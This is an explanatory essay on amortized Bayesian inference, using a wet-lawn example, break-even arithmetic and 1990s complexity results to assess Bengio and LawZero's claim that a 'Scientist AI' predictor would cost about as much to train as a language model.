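# The claim that amortized posterior inference costs about as much as ordinary training

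## What is hard about computing a posterior, and what does amortization change?

Bayesian inference gives each possible explanation of some data a probability and revises those probabilities as more data arrive. Except in small problems, computing the revised probabilities exactly takes too long, so people approximate them. One way to do this is amortized inference, which uses a lot of computation to train a neural network once so that it can then answer many questions with little computation each. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the nonprofit LawZero propose to build a "Scientist AI" this way, with about as much computation as it takes to train a language model. The system would answer questions with probabilities averaged over all plausible theories of the world. Whether they can build it with that much computation depends on which parts of inference take the most computation and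 how much of it a trained network can save.

### A wet lawn

Murphy (2001), in *An introduction to graphical models*, gives a small example in which a lawn is wet and either rain or a sprinkler may have wet it. The sky is cloudy half the time. Rain falls with probability 0.8 under cloud and 0.2 under a clear sky; the sprinkler runs with probability 0.1 under cloud and 0.5 under a clear sky. The grass gets wet with probability 0.9 from rain alone or the sprinkler alone, and 0.99 from both together. It stays dry if there is neither. Someone who sees only the grass has to infer three latent variables, which the data do not show directly: sky, sprinkler and rain.

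Each combination of the three is a theory of why the grass is wet. Its *prior* is its probability before anyone looks at the lawn. For cloud, rain and no sprinkler this is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Its *likelihood* is the probability of the data if the theory is true, here 0.9. The product of the two, 0.324, is the theory's *score*. Bayes' rule turns scores into *posterior* probabilities by dividing each one by the sum of them all:

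P(theory | data) = P(theory) × P(data | theory) / P(data)

The sum, P(data), is 0.6471. Murphy's numbers give six theories with a score above zero:

| Sky | Sprinkler | Rain | Score | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cloudy | off | yes | 0.3240 | 0.501 |
| clear | on | no | 0.1800 | 0.278 |
| clear | on | yes | 0.0495 | 0.076 |
| clear | off | yes | 0.0450 | 0.070 |
| cloudy | on | yes | 0.0396 | 0.061 |
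| cloudy | on | no | 0.0090 | 0.014 |

Adding the rows that contain rain, across all states of the sky and the sprinkler, gives a probability of rain of 0.708. The same sum for the sprinkler gives 0.430. Summing over the variables we are not asking about is called *marginalization*.

The *posterior predictive* extends this to new questions. Suppose a neighbour has no sprinkler, and rain wets the neighbour's lawn with probability 0.9. Weighting each theory's prediction about that lawn by its posterior probability and adding the results gives 0.708 × 0.9, or about 0.64. Someone who took the most probable theory in the table as true would answer 0.9. The purpose of a system like Scientist AI would be to average in this way, so that its answers reflect the remaining doubt.

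### Why the sum gets out of hand

Three yes/no variables make eight combinations, and each further variable doubles the number. With 30 unobserved causes, such as a burst pipe, heavy dew or a neighbour's hose, the sum has 2³⁰ terms, a little over a billion. A computer that evaluates a billion terms a second would take about one second to compute the sum. With 60 causes, it would take about 37 years.

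An algorithm called variable elimination can sometimes reduce the work by pushing each sum as far inside the formula as it will go, so that the computer never writes out the full list of combinations. Murphy explains that its running time is still exponential in the size of the largest cluster of variables it has to treat jointly. That cluster is large wherever one variable has many direct causes, as with the lawn that has 30. Once the grass is known to be wet, learning that one cause occurred makes the others less likely. In the example worked out in *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks*, learning that it rained lowers the probability of the sprinkler from 0.430 to 0.1945. The probability of each cause then depends on all the others, so the sum does not split into small, separate sums.

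The example also assumes that the causal arrows are known, but scientists are often trying to find them. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, point out that if two variables are correlated, one cannot in general distinguish "A causes B" from "B causes A" by passive observation, however much data one collects. A posterior then has to cover whole causal models. Scoring even one model requires integrating over every possible strength of its causal links, and P(data), the sum over all models, is "almost always intractable".

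Scoring a single, fully specified theory is often feasible because it takes only one prior and one likelihood. The hard part is computing the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule, over all candidate theories. The approximations below all avoid computing it.

### One query at a time

The standard method is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which uses the fact that the ratio of two posteriors equals the ratio of their scores, because the sum cancels. It starts from some theory, makes a small random change and compares the scores. The simplest version, the Metropolis rule, always accepts a change that raises the score, and accepts one that lowers it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new score to the old. If the chain is at the top row of the table, switching the sprinkler on would lower the score from 0.324 to 0.0396, so the chain accepts that change about one time in eight. In the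 long run, the share of time the chain spends on each theory approaches that theory's posterior probability.

The chain may have to run for a very long time. The top two rows of the table together hold 78% of the posterior, but they differ in all three variables, so a chain that changes one variable at a time has to pass through rows with scores below 0.05 to get from one to the other. In the lawn example, it soon does. Jain and colleagues note that the crossing can take exponential time in high-dimensional problems, where the probable regions (the *modes*) are tiny and far apart.

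MCMC also reuses nothing from one query to the next. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) calls such algorithms "memoryless" because answering the same query twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones. This hardly matters for a single important dataset, but it matters a good deal in radio astronomy. According to *VROOM-SBI* (Pal and Jagannathan, 2026), fitting a model of magnetized plasma takes a few minutes for one line of sight, and a typical image has 4096 × 4096 pixels.

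### One network for many queries

An inference network replaces the MCMC chain with a function that takes the evidence as input (grass wet, sky unknown, no dew) and returns a probability or a sample from an approximate posterior in one pass or a short fixed series of passes. The search that MCMC would have done for each query happens during training. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) describes an early version of the idea, in which computation done upfront makes a wide range of later queries fast. The word "amortized" comes from accounting, where it means writing off an initial cost over time.

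Amortization can work only if queries have something in common. With 30 causes and the lawn, there are 31 variables, each of which may be observed to be true, observed to be false or unobserved. That makes 3³¹, or about 600 trillion, possible bodies of evidence. Any training run will cover only a tiny fraction of them, so the network has to generalize. Jain and colleagues consider this the main advantage over MCMC. If three known modes lie on a grid, a trained model may predict a fourth at the empty corner, whereas an MCMC chain would have to find it by chance. How often real problems have this kind of structure is an empirical question.

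Dependence on training also has drawbacks. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, warn that accuracy degrades when the data come from a process unlike the one used in training. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), on a psychological model of quick decisions, notes that a network is tied to the number of parameters and the experimental design it was trained on, and that training a new network for every design uses up the computation amortization saves.

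### Learning from samples and learning from a score

There are two quite different ways to train an inference network, and which one is available explains much of the disagreement about how much compute training takes.

Learning from samples requires a model that can be run forwards. For the lawn, each run draws a sky, then a sprinkler setting and rain that depend on it, then wet or dry grass, and records all of these values. After many runs, the network is given only the grass from each draw and trained to predict the rest. The loss on each example is −log q(θ | D), where D is the data, θ the hidden values and q the network's probabilities. About 65% of draws have wet grass, and about 71% of those have rain, so the network minimizes its average loss by assigning rain a probability of 0.708 when the grass is wet. It learns this from the frequencies in the draws, without anyone computing the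 sum. This is ordinary supervised learning, since every example includes its answer, and the next-token pretraining of a language model has the same form. Pal and Jagannathan trained a network this way, with a baseline of 4,096,000 simulated spectra for a model with one plasma component. The trained network draws 5,000 posterior samples in under a tenth of a second.

According to *In-Context Parametric Inference* (Mittal, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the pairs of θ and D must come from the true data-generating process and cover the kinds of cases the network will be used on later.

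Learning from a score applies when one can score any theory on request but has no examples labelled with the right theory. The network therefore has to propose theories itself. The training program scores each complete proposal, called a *rollout*, and adjusts the network so that its probabilities become closer to proportional to the scores. A common objective is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log q(θ | D) − log score(θ) over the network's own proposals, plus a constant that contains the unknown sum.

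The difficulty comes from training the network on its own proposals. Suppose a network puts all its probability on the first row of the table and none on the dry day with the sprinkler running. If it learns from samples, 28% of the wet-grass examples show that dry day, and the loss on each of them, −log 0, is infinite. The reverse divergence of the same network is log(1/0.501), about 0.69, and its training data never includes that dry day because the network never proposes it. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) therefore calls the reverse objective mode-seeking and the sample-based one mass-covering. Other score-based objectives, including those of generative flow networks (GFlowNets), allow training on proposals the network would be unlikely to make itself, but proposals worth scoring still have to be found.

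Training on samples gives a better network on some problems and a worse one on others. Mittal and colleagues trained the same kinds of network both ways. On a 100-dimensional linear regression, the sample-trained networks predicted somewhat better, with losses of about 25 against 29. On a nonlinear regression with 25-dimensional inputs, they did far worse, with losses of about 270 against 102. The two methods differ more clearly in what they require beforehand. For a lawn or a radio source, a simulator can produce as many examples with known answers as training needs. For theories of the world, there is no stock of datasets labelled with the true theory. One could draw theories from the prior and simulate the data each would have produced, but the draws would have to come close enough to the actual world to be useful, and finding such theories is a large part of the original problem.

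### When training pays for itself

Let T be the cost of training, m the cost of one query by the per-query method and q, from here on, the cost of one query to the network. For N queries the per-query method costs N × m, and the network costs T + N × q. The two are equal at the break-even count

N* = T / (m − q)

With T = 1,000 GPU-hours, m = 2 and q = 0.001, the break-even point is 1,000 / 1.999, or about 500 queries. At 10,000 queries, MCMC would use 20,000 GPU-hours and the network 1,010. The value of q barely matters as long as it is far below m. Each retraining adds another T, so retraining once raises the break-even point to about 1,000 queries.

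The number of uses needed for amortization to break even varies widely. *From Mice to Trains* (2026) reports a toy problem on graphs in which training took 38.85 minutes. MCMC then took 33 minutes for 500 graphs, and the trained network took 0.92 seconds for the same 500, so the formula gives a break-even near 590 graphs. In *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026), training needed about as many runs of the physical model as one MCMC fit of one pair of stars. If those runs account for most of the compute, the network breaks even almost at once. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) derives a rule of thumb for a sampler that learns from a score. Training breaks even after the sampler has produced roughly as many samples as the number of reward-scored samples used in training.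 This happens sooner when scores take more compute, because each later sample then saves more.

Amortized posteriors are often less accurate than the posteriors they replace, whereas the comparisons above assume equal accuracy. *LinearPFN* (2026) tests a network that decides which variables matter in a linear model. On 2,299 datasets small enough for the exact posterior to be computed, the exact posterior had a coefficient error of 0.050, and the network's was 0.015 higher. In the linear regression of Mittal and colleagues, the true posterior and the best MCMC runs both had a loss of 14.5, while the amortized posteriors ranged from 22.9 to 32.7. *Joint Flow-Matching Posteriors for Overlapping LISA Galactic Binaries* (2026), on gravitational-wave signals, puts the break-even at 32 or 64 data windows, depending on the frequency band, if an MCMC chain takes an hour. But even after the longest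 training, the network's frequency estimates were 1.1 to 2.2 times as wide as the chains'.

A fair comparison has to account for that gap. One could stop the MCMC runs early, when their answers are as rough as the network's. If that lowers m from 2 to 0.5, the break-even count in the worked example rises from 500 to about 2,000 queries. One could also correct the network's answers, as *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) suggests, with importance sampling (reweighting the draws by their scores) and with MCMC where needed. That raises q. At q = 1 the break-even count is 1,000 queries, and at q = 2 training never breaks even. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) defines break-even by effective sample size (the number of independent draws the output is worth) per unit of time. This corrects for the similarity between successive MCMC draws, but it does not show whether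 a network's independent draws come from the wrong distribution.

The formula has a further problem when applied to theories of the world. No known per-query method would finish in useful time, so there is no realistic value of m to use. If m is set extremely large, N* falls below one, and amortization looks worthwhile even for a single query, whatever the value of T. The claim about Scientist AI therefore needs an estimate of T itself, for a stated accuracy.

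## What have the proponents claimed about the cost?

The claim that amortized inference takes about as much compute as ordinary training combines four claims. The first is that one training run does most of the computation that separate queries would otherwise need. The second is that this run takes about as much compute as training a language model. The third is that each query then takes little compute, and the fourth is that the answers are accurate enough to rely on. Bengio and his coauthors have made all four since 2023, some much more firmly than others. The second matters most for total compute, and it rests mainly on a few remarks in an interview and half a sentence in a paper.

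### Moving the work into training

In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Bengio and Hu (2023) write that amortization "trades a computationally expensive training procedure for fast inference", but they do not say how much computation the training takes. They propose dividing an AI system into a world model, which holds knowledge about how things work, and an inference machine, which uses that knowledge to answer questions. Their example is Go, which has a few simple rules but takes a very large network to play at champion level. The world model can therefore be compact, while the inference machine should be large because larger networks approximate better. They compare the inference machine to a scientist who can answer hard questions quickly after two decades of practice, and relying on MCMC to skipping school and working out every answer from scratch.

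Bengio and Hu's training method makes it hard to guess how much compute training would take. The inference machine would learn from queries to the system's own world model, so only compute limits the supply of training examples. This lets developers use a very large network without worrying about overfitting. It also means that training isn't roughly limited by a finite stock of text, as a language model's pretraining is. Developers could keep training to get closer to the right answers, and Bengio and Hu do not say how close the answers need to be.

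Bengio's 2024 paper *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* applied the idea to safety, proposing a system that would refuse an action if any plausible theory predicted that it would cause serious harm. Theories could be computer programs of any length, with each extra bit halving a theory's prior probability. Bengio expected a neural network to handle this enormous space more efficiently than MCMC because it can exploit regularities across theories. He also listed overcoming the "known inefficiency of Bayesian posterior inference" as part of the research still to be done. He proposed amortization as a way to make inference computationally feasible, but did not claim to have shown that it would work.

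A year later, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presented a research plan with separate networks for the world model and the inference machine. The world model would generate causal theories in proportion to their posterior probability. It would have to learn from a score rather than from samples, and the plan suggests using GFlowNets for this. The inference machine would train on examples simulated from the theories.

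Bengio and colleagues write that one incurs the cost of training the inference machine "once and for all", and that the run-time cost of inference "can be much lower". Both statements apply only to the inference machine. For the world model, they caution that researchers had so far tried these methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier model to generate. They also write that, to their knowledge, nobody had explored neural-network-based inference with latent variables at frontier scale.

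The same plan includes an argument that the approach would save data. The laws of physics take very few bits to write down, so a fairly small number of well-chosen experiments could in principle identify them, but predicting a molecule's properties from those laws takes compute-heavy simulations or large networks. A system that learned the laws first could simulate much of its training data, so it would need fewer real observations, but it would need compute to run the simulations.

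### One dataset and many questions

By July 2026 the design had changed. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system built around one network, the Predictor. It takes a statement y and a context x, both in natural language, mathematics or code, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. The correct answer, which training is meant to approach, is the posterior

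P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

where P_0 is the prior and D_n is a dataset of n observations.

The dataset consists of ordinary text and scientific data, which a preprocessing step called *contextualization* converts before the network is trained on them. Most sentences become *communication acts*, which record that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. In one of the paper's examples, the training data would record as a fact that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. Whether the Earth is accelerating upward would be a latent variable, to which the Predictor has to assign a probability. A different syntax marks direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and hypotheses about the world use the same syntax. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization has to achieve but do not provide a finished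 algorithm, so its cost is also unknown.

A second model, the Explainer, generates latent statements that might explain an observation or help answer a question. If the observation is that someone claimed X, the Explainer has to include "X is true" among them. The Predictor then assigns each statement a probability. During training, these probabilities produce gradients that train the Predictor on things not directly observed in the data.

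In the lawn example, someone asks whether the neighbour's lawn is wet, and the Explainer proposes the latent statement "it rained". Given that the first lawn is wet, a perfect Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.708. It gives the neighbour's lawn a 0.9 probability of being wet if it rained and 0 if it did not. The system draws "rain" or "no rain" many times with those probabilities and averages the resulting answers, which gives about 0.64. This is the same posterior predictive as before, obtained without listing every combination of sky, sprinkler and rain. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a device for computational efficiency.

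Amortization works differently here than in most of the scientific applications described earlier. The radio astronomy network spreads its training compute over millions of datasets, whereas the Predictor has a single dataset, fixed throughout a training run, and so only one posterior over theories to approximate. Any saving in compute therefore has to come from people asking many questions about that posterior. Each question can still be a hard inference problem, because its context may contain new evidence that changes which theories are probable. The number of possible questions is "typically astronomically large", as Bengio and colleagues put it, so here too the network has to generalize.

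A few new facts can go into the context of a question, but adding many observations to the fixed dataset requires another training run. Asked about this in an interview, Bengio said that the system would currently need retraining or fine-tuning on new data, and that he hoped to borrow methods other researchers develop for continual learning.

### The comparison with a language model

The most direct statement about T, the cost of training, comes from the same interview. In April 2026, Bengio told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that runs a podcast, "I don't expect the cost to be really significantly different." His reason was that developers would use the same kind of neural network, optimization method and raw text, and would change only the training objective and the way the data are presented to the network. He added that building, trying out and scaling up the system would have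 a cost of its own.

Later in the interview he said that the mathematical safety guarantees require training from scratch, which would cost as much as training a full model. He did not say whether that cost included the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. He said that his objective is much closer in form to pretraining than to reinforcement learning, and that pretraining works better.

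If the Predictor has the same architecture and size as a given language model, one pass through it on a text of the same length takes about the same compute. The total also depends on the number of passes, and in this respect training the Predictor only partly resembles pretraining. When the Predictor predicts communication acts, it has the right answers to learn from, as a language model does in pretraining, because the data record what people said. But it has no recorded answer for most latent statements, such as whether what people said is true. It can learn about those only from how well they explain the records, which takes additional evaluations and depends on the Explainer finding good explanations.

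The training also has to cover questions that a language model's pretraining does not specifically target. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to answer questions about what would happen if the system released a particular answer, and they require training to give non-negligible weight to questions about harm. Neither these requirements nor the use of the same network and text establishes whether the run would be the same size as pretraining or much larger.

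One sentence in the 2026 paper could be mistaken for a stronger claim. It ends an informal argument that a Predictor would keep all of a language model's ability to predict text. For each word that could follow "The grass is", one can write a statement that is true if the source continued with that word, whatever came after it. The Predictor's probabilities for these statements together form a next-word distribution, which is what a language model produces. A good Predictor therefore contains the information a language model needs, and the paper concludes that this holds with "the same dataset and compute as standard LLMs".

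The argument is about what else a Predictor could do if it already approximates its target well. To support the claim about cost, it would have to show that the compute used to train a language model is enough to train a good Predictor. A program that plays perfect chess can also recognize legal moves, but that doesn't mean the compute needed to learn the rules is enough to learn perfect chess. Bengio and colleagues call the claim an engineering requirement and say they have not verified empirically that current training procedures meet it. They label it a "claim" and reserve "theorem" and "proposition" for formal results.

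A company's total spending would depend on what it used the system for. It could use the system as a guardrail, which checks the actions another AI proposes and blocks those likely to cause harm. Wiblin suggested that this would double the compute, since the company would train a conventional agent and then an equally capable Scientist AI. Bengio agreed that this was roughly right, and said that using a full-size language model as the monitor also doubles the compute. Elsewhere in the interview, he said a guardrail might need less compute than the agent because it specializes in predicting harm. He expected a Scientist AI that acts as an agent itself to need a network and a compute budget similar to those of state-of-the-art systems.

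Bengio went further, saying he expects a Scientist AI to outperform a standard model trained with the same data and compute, because it would reason in explicit steps and learn causal mechanisms that stay the same when circumstances change. Wiblin was sceptical and said AI companies would be putting more money into the approach if this were true. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies focused on small changes to their current methods. The companies' lack of interest is weak evidence against his claim, since they had little to evaluate at the time. But Bengio did not cite a training run that supported his prediction.

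### What "cheap" and "accurate" mean

The proponents have fairly consistently said that queries will be fast, but they have always allowed for exceptions. The 2025 paper allowed for extra computation at run time to refine an answer, much as the Go program AlphaGo searches through possible moves before it plays. In the 2026 design, the system can answer with the Predictor alone or average over several sets of statements from the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues write Q(y | x) for both. Their accuracy argument is therefore about a system that may use many passes per question, while the fastest queries use only one.

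The accuracy argument describes what happens as training compute grows without limit. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero when the Predictor matches the posterior exactly and positive otherwise. Perfect optimization would therefore reach the posterior, but this requirement does not determine how close a given compute budget gets. They then assume that training converges, meaning that as training continues, an allowed error δ shrinks towards zero and so does the share of questions on which the Predictor is off by more than δ.

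They use this to prove that the Predictor will rarely be confident when the posterior is not. At one setting of their definition, for example, a failure is an answer above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or an answer below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. The proof is only a few lines long because every such failure involves an error of more than five percentage points, and they have already assumed that errors of that size become rare.

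Estimating T requires knowing the rate of convergence. A training run the size of a language model's might get close enough if halving the error takes twice the compute, but probably would not if it takes a hundred times the compute. The assumption is compatible with either rate. Bengio and colleagues describe their accuracy guarantees as "explicitly asymptotic" and leave the measurement of errors due to limited compute to future work. They also acknowledge that, after any finite amount of training, there may be unusual questions on which the Predictor is overconfident.

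For a system with a limited budget, the proponents suggest safety margins and abstention. Suppose a guardrail should release an answer only if the posterior probability of harm is below 1%. If the Predictor's error is at most 0.5 percentage points, the guardrail can safely release answers whose estimated probability of harm is below 0.5%. If the error can reach a full percentage point, no estimate is low enough, and the guardrail has to withhold every answer. A Predictor trained with too little compute could therefore be cautious but useless. Lower thresholds require a more accurate Predictor, and the threshold for a catastrophe would need to be far below 1%. The margin also works only if the size of the error is known.

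The cost of training is hard to separate from the accuracy of the answers, because one can train some network of the right form on a language model's budget by stopping when the money runs out. The claim becomes interesting once it includes a limit on how far the network may be from the posterior at that point, and on which questions. The proponents have not yet given such a number.

### The planned experiments and the money for them

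Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy. He was negotiating with several governments and expected the total to reach hundreds of millions of dollars "pretty soon". He thought that would be enough for a proof of concept, which could persuade companies or governments to spend the billions needed to train a full-scale model from scratch. That figure is the closest he came to giving a price for T, and it seems to follow from his view that a Scientist AI would cost as much as a frontier model rather than from an independent estimate.

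He described two sets of experiments. In one, LawZero would take a large pretrained model, preferably before any reinforcement learning, and fine-tune it with the new objective and contextualized data. This is much cheaper than training from scratch and produces a more capable system, but the mathematical guarantees no longer apply. The researchers would measure whether deceptive behaviour declines as fine-tuning continues and whether the model keeps its other abilities.

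LawZero has already run into a difficulty with the second measurement. Bengio said that most open-weight models do worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had overfitted them to the benchmarks. A drop in scores would therefore not show by itself that the Scientist AI objective had damaged the model. One solution would be to fine-tune a second copy on ordinary text for just as long and compare the two. Even then, the experiment would provide little evidence about the cost of a full training run, because the model would have acquired most of its knowledge during pretraining.

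The other set of experiments is more informative about cost. LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare each with an open-weight model of the same size trained on the same data, looking at capability and safety, above all honesty. When Bengio described this plan, he mentioned keeping size and data equal but said nothing about compute. If the Scientist AI version needed ten times as many passes through the network to do as well as the open-weight model, the comparison could show that it was more honest and still count against the claim about cost.

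## Do hardness results rule out cheap amortized inference?

In the 1990s, computer scientists proved that Bayesian inference is computationally hard in general, even when approximate answers are acceptable. This limits what a trained network can do, whatever LawZero's experiments find, although the proofs are not about neural networks and a long training run at first seems to get around them.

### Three results from the 1990s

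NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, in time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's length. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that fast algorithms for every problem in NP are impossible.

The standard example is *satisfiability*. A problem might have 100 coins, each showing heads or tails, and a list of conditions (*clauses*) such as "coin 1 is heads, or coin 2 is tails, or coin 3 is heads". The task is to decide whether some arrangement meets every clause. Checking one arrangement is easy, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every list.

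Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that exact inference is at least as hard as satisfiability. A Bayesian network, like the lawn model, has a graph of causes and a table of probabilities for each variable. According to *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013), the proof works because such a network can encode a satisfiability problem. For example, a network could describe 100 fair coins in a sealed box and a lamp that lights exactly when the coins meet every clause on the list. The probability that the lamp lights is the number of coin arrangements that meet every clause, divided by 2¹⁰⁰. Anyone who could always compute this probability could tell whether it is zero, and so whether the list is satisfiable.

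Cooper's result concerns the worst case over all graphs and all choices of observed variables, as Suermondt and Cooper (1991) explain in *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks*. For some kinds of graph, exact algorithms take much less than exponential time.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate answers are hard to guarantee too. According to the textbook chapter *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, it is NP-hard to estimate a posterior probability with an absolute error below 0.5, or to within a constant factor. A program that answers "50%" to every question is never off by more than 0.5, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a smaller maximum error than that program unless P = NP.

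The sealed box shows why. Suppose the lamp is on, but it has a fault that can light it whatever the coins show, and this fault is a thousand times less probable than any single arrangement of the coins. If some arrangement meets all the clauses, it is a far more probable explanation than the fault, whose posterior probability is below 0.1%. If no arrangement does, the fault is the only explanation left and its probability is 1. Estimating the fault's probability to within 0.49 would therefore distinguish the two cases and decide satisfiability. Random sampling does not help in general because, as Huggins notes, a fast randomized algorithm would also have consequences that complexity theorists do not believe.

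Small probabilities also cause a problem for methods that estimate by simulation, because rarer events take more simulations to observe. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that it is NP-hard even to determine whether the required number of simulations is finite, since it is finite only if the event is possible. The same difficulty arises for a guardrail that must distinguish a very improbable catastrophe from an impossible one.

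The third result is that a system can find a good theory quickly and still be unable to work out how probable it is. Suppose that every clause asks only for heads, as in "coin 1 or coin 2 is heads" and "coin 2 or coin 3 is heads". All heads always works, so finding one working arrangement is trivial. But the posterior probability that coin 2 is heads, given that a lamp without faults is on, is the share of working arrangements in which it is heads. With three coins, five arrangements work and coin 2 is heads in four of them, so the answer is 0.8. Roth (1993) proved in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that this counting is intractable for long lists, and that even approximate counting is intractable for most of the restricted kinds of list he studied. Several looser kinds of approximation that people use in practice are no easier in theory, according to *On the Hardness of Probabilistic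 Inference Relaxations*.

### Training as precomputed advice

These theorems are about algorithms that receive the model and the question together. Scientist AI would have one dataset and one prior, and developers could spend months training it before it received its first question, so perhaps they could do the hard computation in advance.

Researchers in logic have studied this idea under the name *knowledge compilation*. Kautz and Selman (1996), in *Knowledge Compilation and Theory Approximation*, translated a logical theory into two simpler ones, one weaker than the original and one stronger, which a computer can query in linear time. If the weaker theory implies a statement, the original does too, so the answer is yes. If the stronger theory does not imply it, the answer is no. Otherwise, the system returns "don't know" or uses slower reasoning. Kautz and Selman reported substantial computational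 savings on hard problems and wrote that the computation spent on translation "can be amortized over the total set of subsequent queries". They also proved that no fast algorithm can find the best such translations unless P = NP.

*On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025) has a similar result for probabilities. It is NP-hard to approximate a distribution to within a bounded divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) using any model that computes marginals quickly. This suggests that T could be enormous in the worst case, but developers would incur it only once. The more interesting question is whether unlimited T would be enough.

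A trained network's weights are fixed before it receives a query, which makes them a form of what complexity theorists call advice. The class P/poly contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with the help of advice. As *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) explains, the advice may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. Its size may grow only polynomially with that length, but preparing it may take any amount of time.

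Suppose the sealed box also has a switch for each possible clause. There are 161,700 ways to choose three coins out of 100 and eight ways to specify heads or tails for them, which makes 1,293,600 clauses. The lamp lights if the coins meet every clause whose switch is on, or if the fault occurs. The box never changes, so developers can train a network on it for as long as they like. But each question specifies which switches are on, so the possible questions include every satisfiability problem with three-coin clauses and 100 coins. A network that was always within 0.49 of the posterior probability of a fault would solve all of them.

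With n coins, the number of switches grows roughly as n³, so the box stays fairly small. If the network's size and answering time also grew only polynomially, satisfiability, and therefore all of NP, would be in P/poly. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of problem classes, would then collapse. The task in an NP problem is to decide whether a solution exists. One level up, it is to decide whether some move works against every reply, and each further level adds another turn. If the hierarchy collapsed, the levels above the second would contain no new problems. Complexity researchers consider such a collapse unlikely, as Liberatore (1997) notes in *Compilability of Domain Descriptions in the Language A*.

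Liberatore used one action per clause, instead of a switch, to prove that preprocessing cannot always make it fast to predict the effects of actions. Liberatore and Schaerf, in *Compilability of Abduction*, proved the same for inferring causes from observations, which is the logical counterpart of asking why the grass is wet. In both proofs the preprocessing can take any amount of time, but its result must have polynomial size. A larger T therefore does not help, and neither do extra passes through the network or random samples at query time if their number grows only polynomially.

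This applies to Scientist AI even if no such box exists, because a user could describe one in a question to the Predictor. However, the theorem describes how the required network size grows with the number of coins, but does not determine the size needed for 100 coins or any other particular number.

### When free training examples do not help

Hard settings of the switches might be rare, but cryptography also supplies problems that are hard in typical cases. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but infeasible to invert for nearly all of its outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quicker than finding the factors of 3,233. When the primes have many hundreds of digits, no publicly known method can recover them from their product on existing computers.

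No feasible training run should produce a network that can infer a secret input s from the output f(s) of a one-way function f, because training followed by one query would then be a feasible way to invert f. This is true even though the theory is short and completely known, and the training loss is lowest at the exact posterior. Developers can also generate billions of pairs of s and f(s), so the network can learn from samples and needs no score. But if s is 256 bits long, there are about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs, and a billion examples would leave almost all of them unseen.

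A version of this applies to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) constructs a distribution that encodes f(s) in the fine detail of its numbers. A neural network of moderate size can represent this distribution well, and drawing samples from it is provably fast. But drawing samples that agree with an observation requires inverting f, which takes every algorithm longer than polynomial time if one-way functions exist. If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, no method is much faster than drawing from the prior and keeping only the samples that match. With 40 independent yes/no observations, each true of half the samples, this takes about a trillion draws per match.

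A good world model therefore does not guarantee a good inference machine. Bengio and colleagues write in their 2025 plan that, with synthetic data, "the only limitation is the amount of computational resources available". This is true, but the limitation can be severe. Particle methods, for example, approximate a posterior with a population of weighted samples. Gupta and colleagues note that these methods are guaranteed to reach the right distribution as the number of samples goes to infinity, but that no polynomial number is enough on the hard examples. The proponents' guarantee for the Predictor is also about the limit of unlimited compute.

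A sensible network with limited compute would probably give each bit of s a 50% probability of being 1, but if only one input fits the output, the exact posterior would put nearly all its probability on the correct value of each bit. Bengio and colleagues call the network's kind of doubt "computational uncertainty", because more computation would reduce it and more data would not.

### How much worst cases matter

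The sealed box and the one-way function are hard by design, unlike most questions about lawns, medicines or stars. A trained network only has to do well on the questions it will face, and it can exploit whatever structure they share.

Some kinds of structure make inference provably easy. In one model, a yes/no value passes down a branching tree, sometimes flipping on the way, and the task is to infer the original value from the copies at the bottom. *Parallels Between Phase Transitions and Circuit Complexity?* (2019) proves that a circuit whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of copies can compute this posterior. There are many possible histories of flips, but the tree lets the circuit combine the evidence one branch at a time.

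Randomness in a model can also make inference easier. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, restate that approximate inference is hard for models that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. The sealed box depends on such extreme probabilities, since its clauses are deterministic and its fault is almost impossible. Huggins reports that Dagum and Luby found a randomized algorithm that approximates posteriors in polynomial time for models without these extremes. He concludes that determinism is the main obstacle to fast inference.

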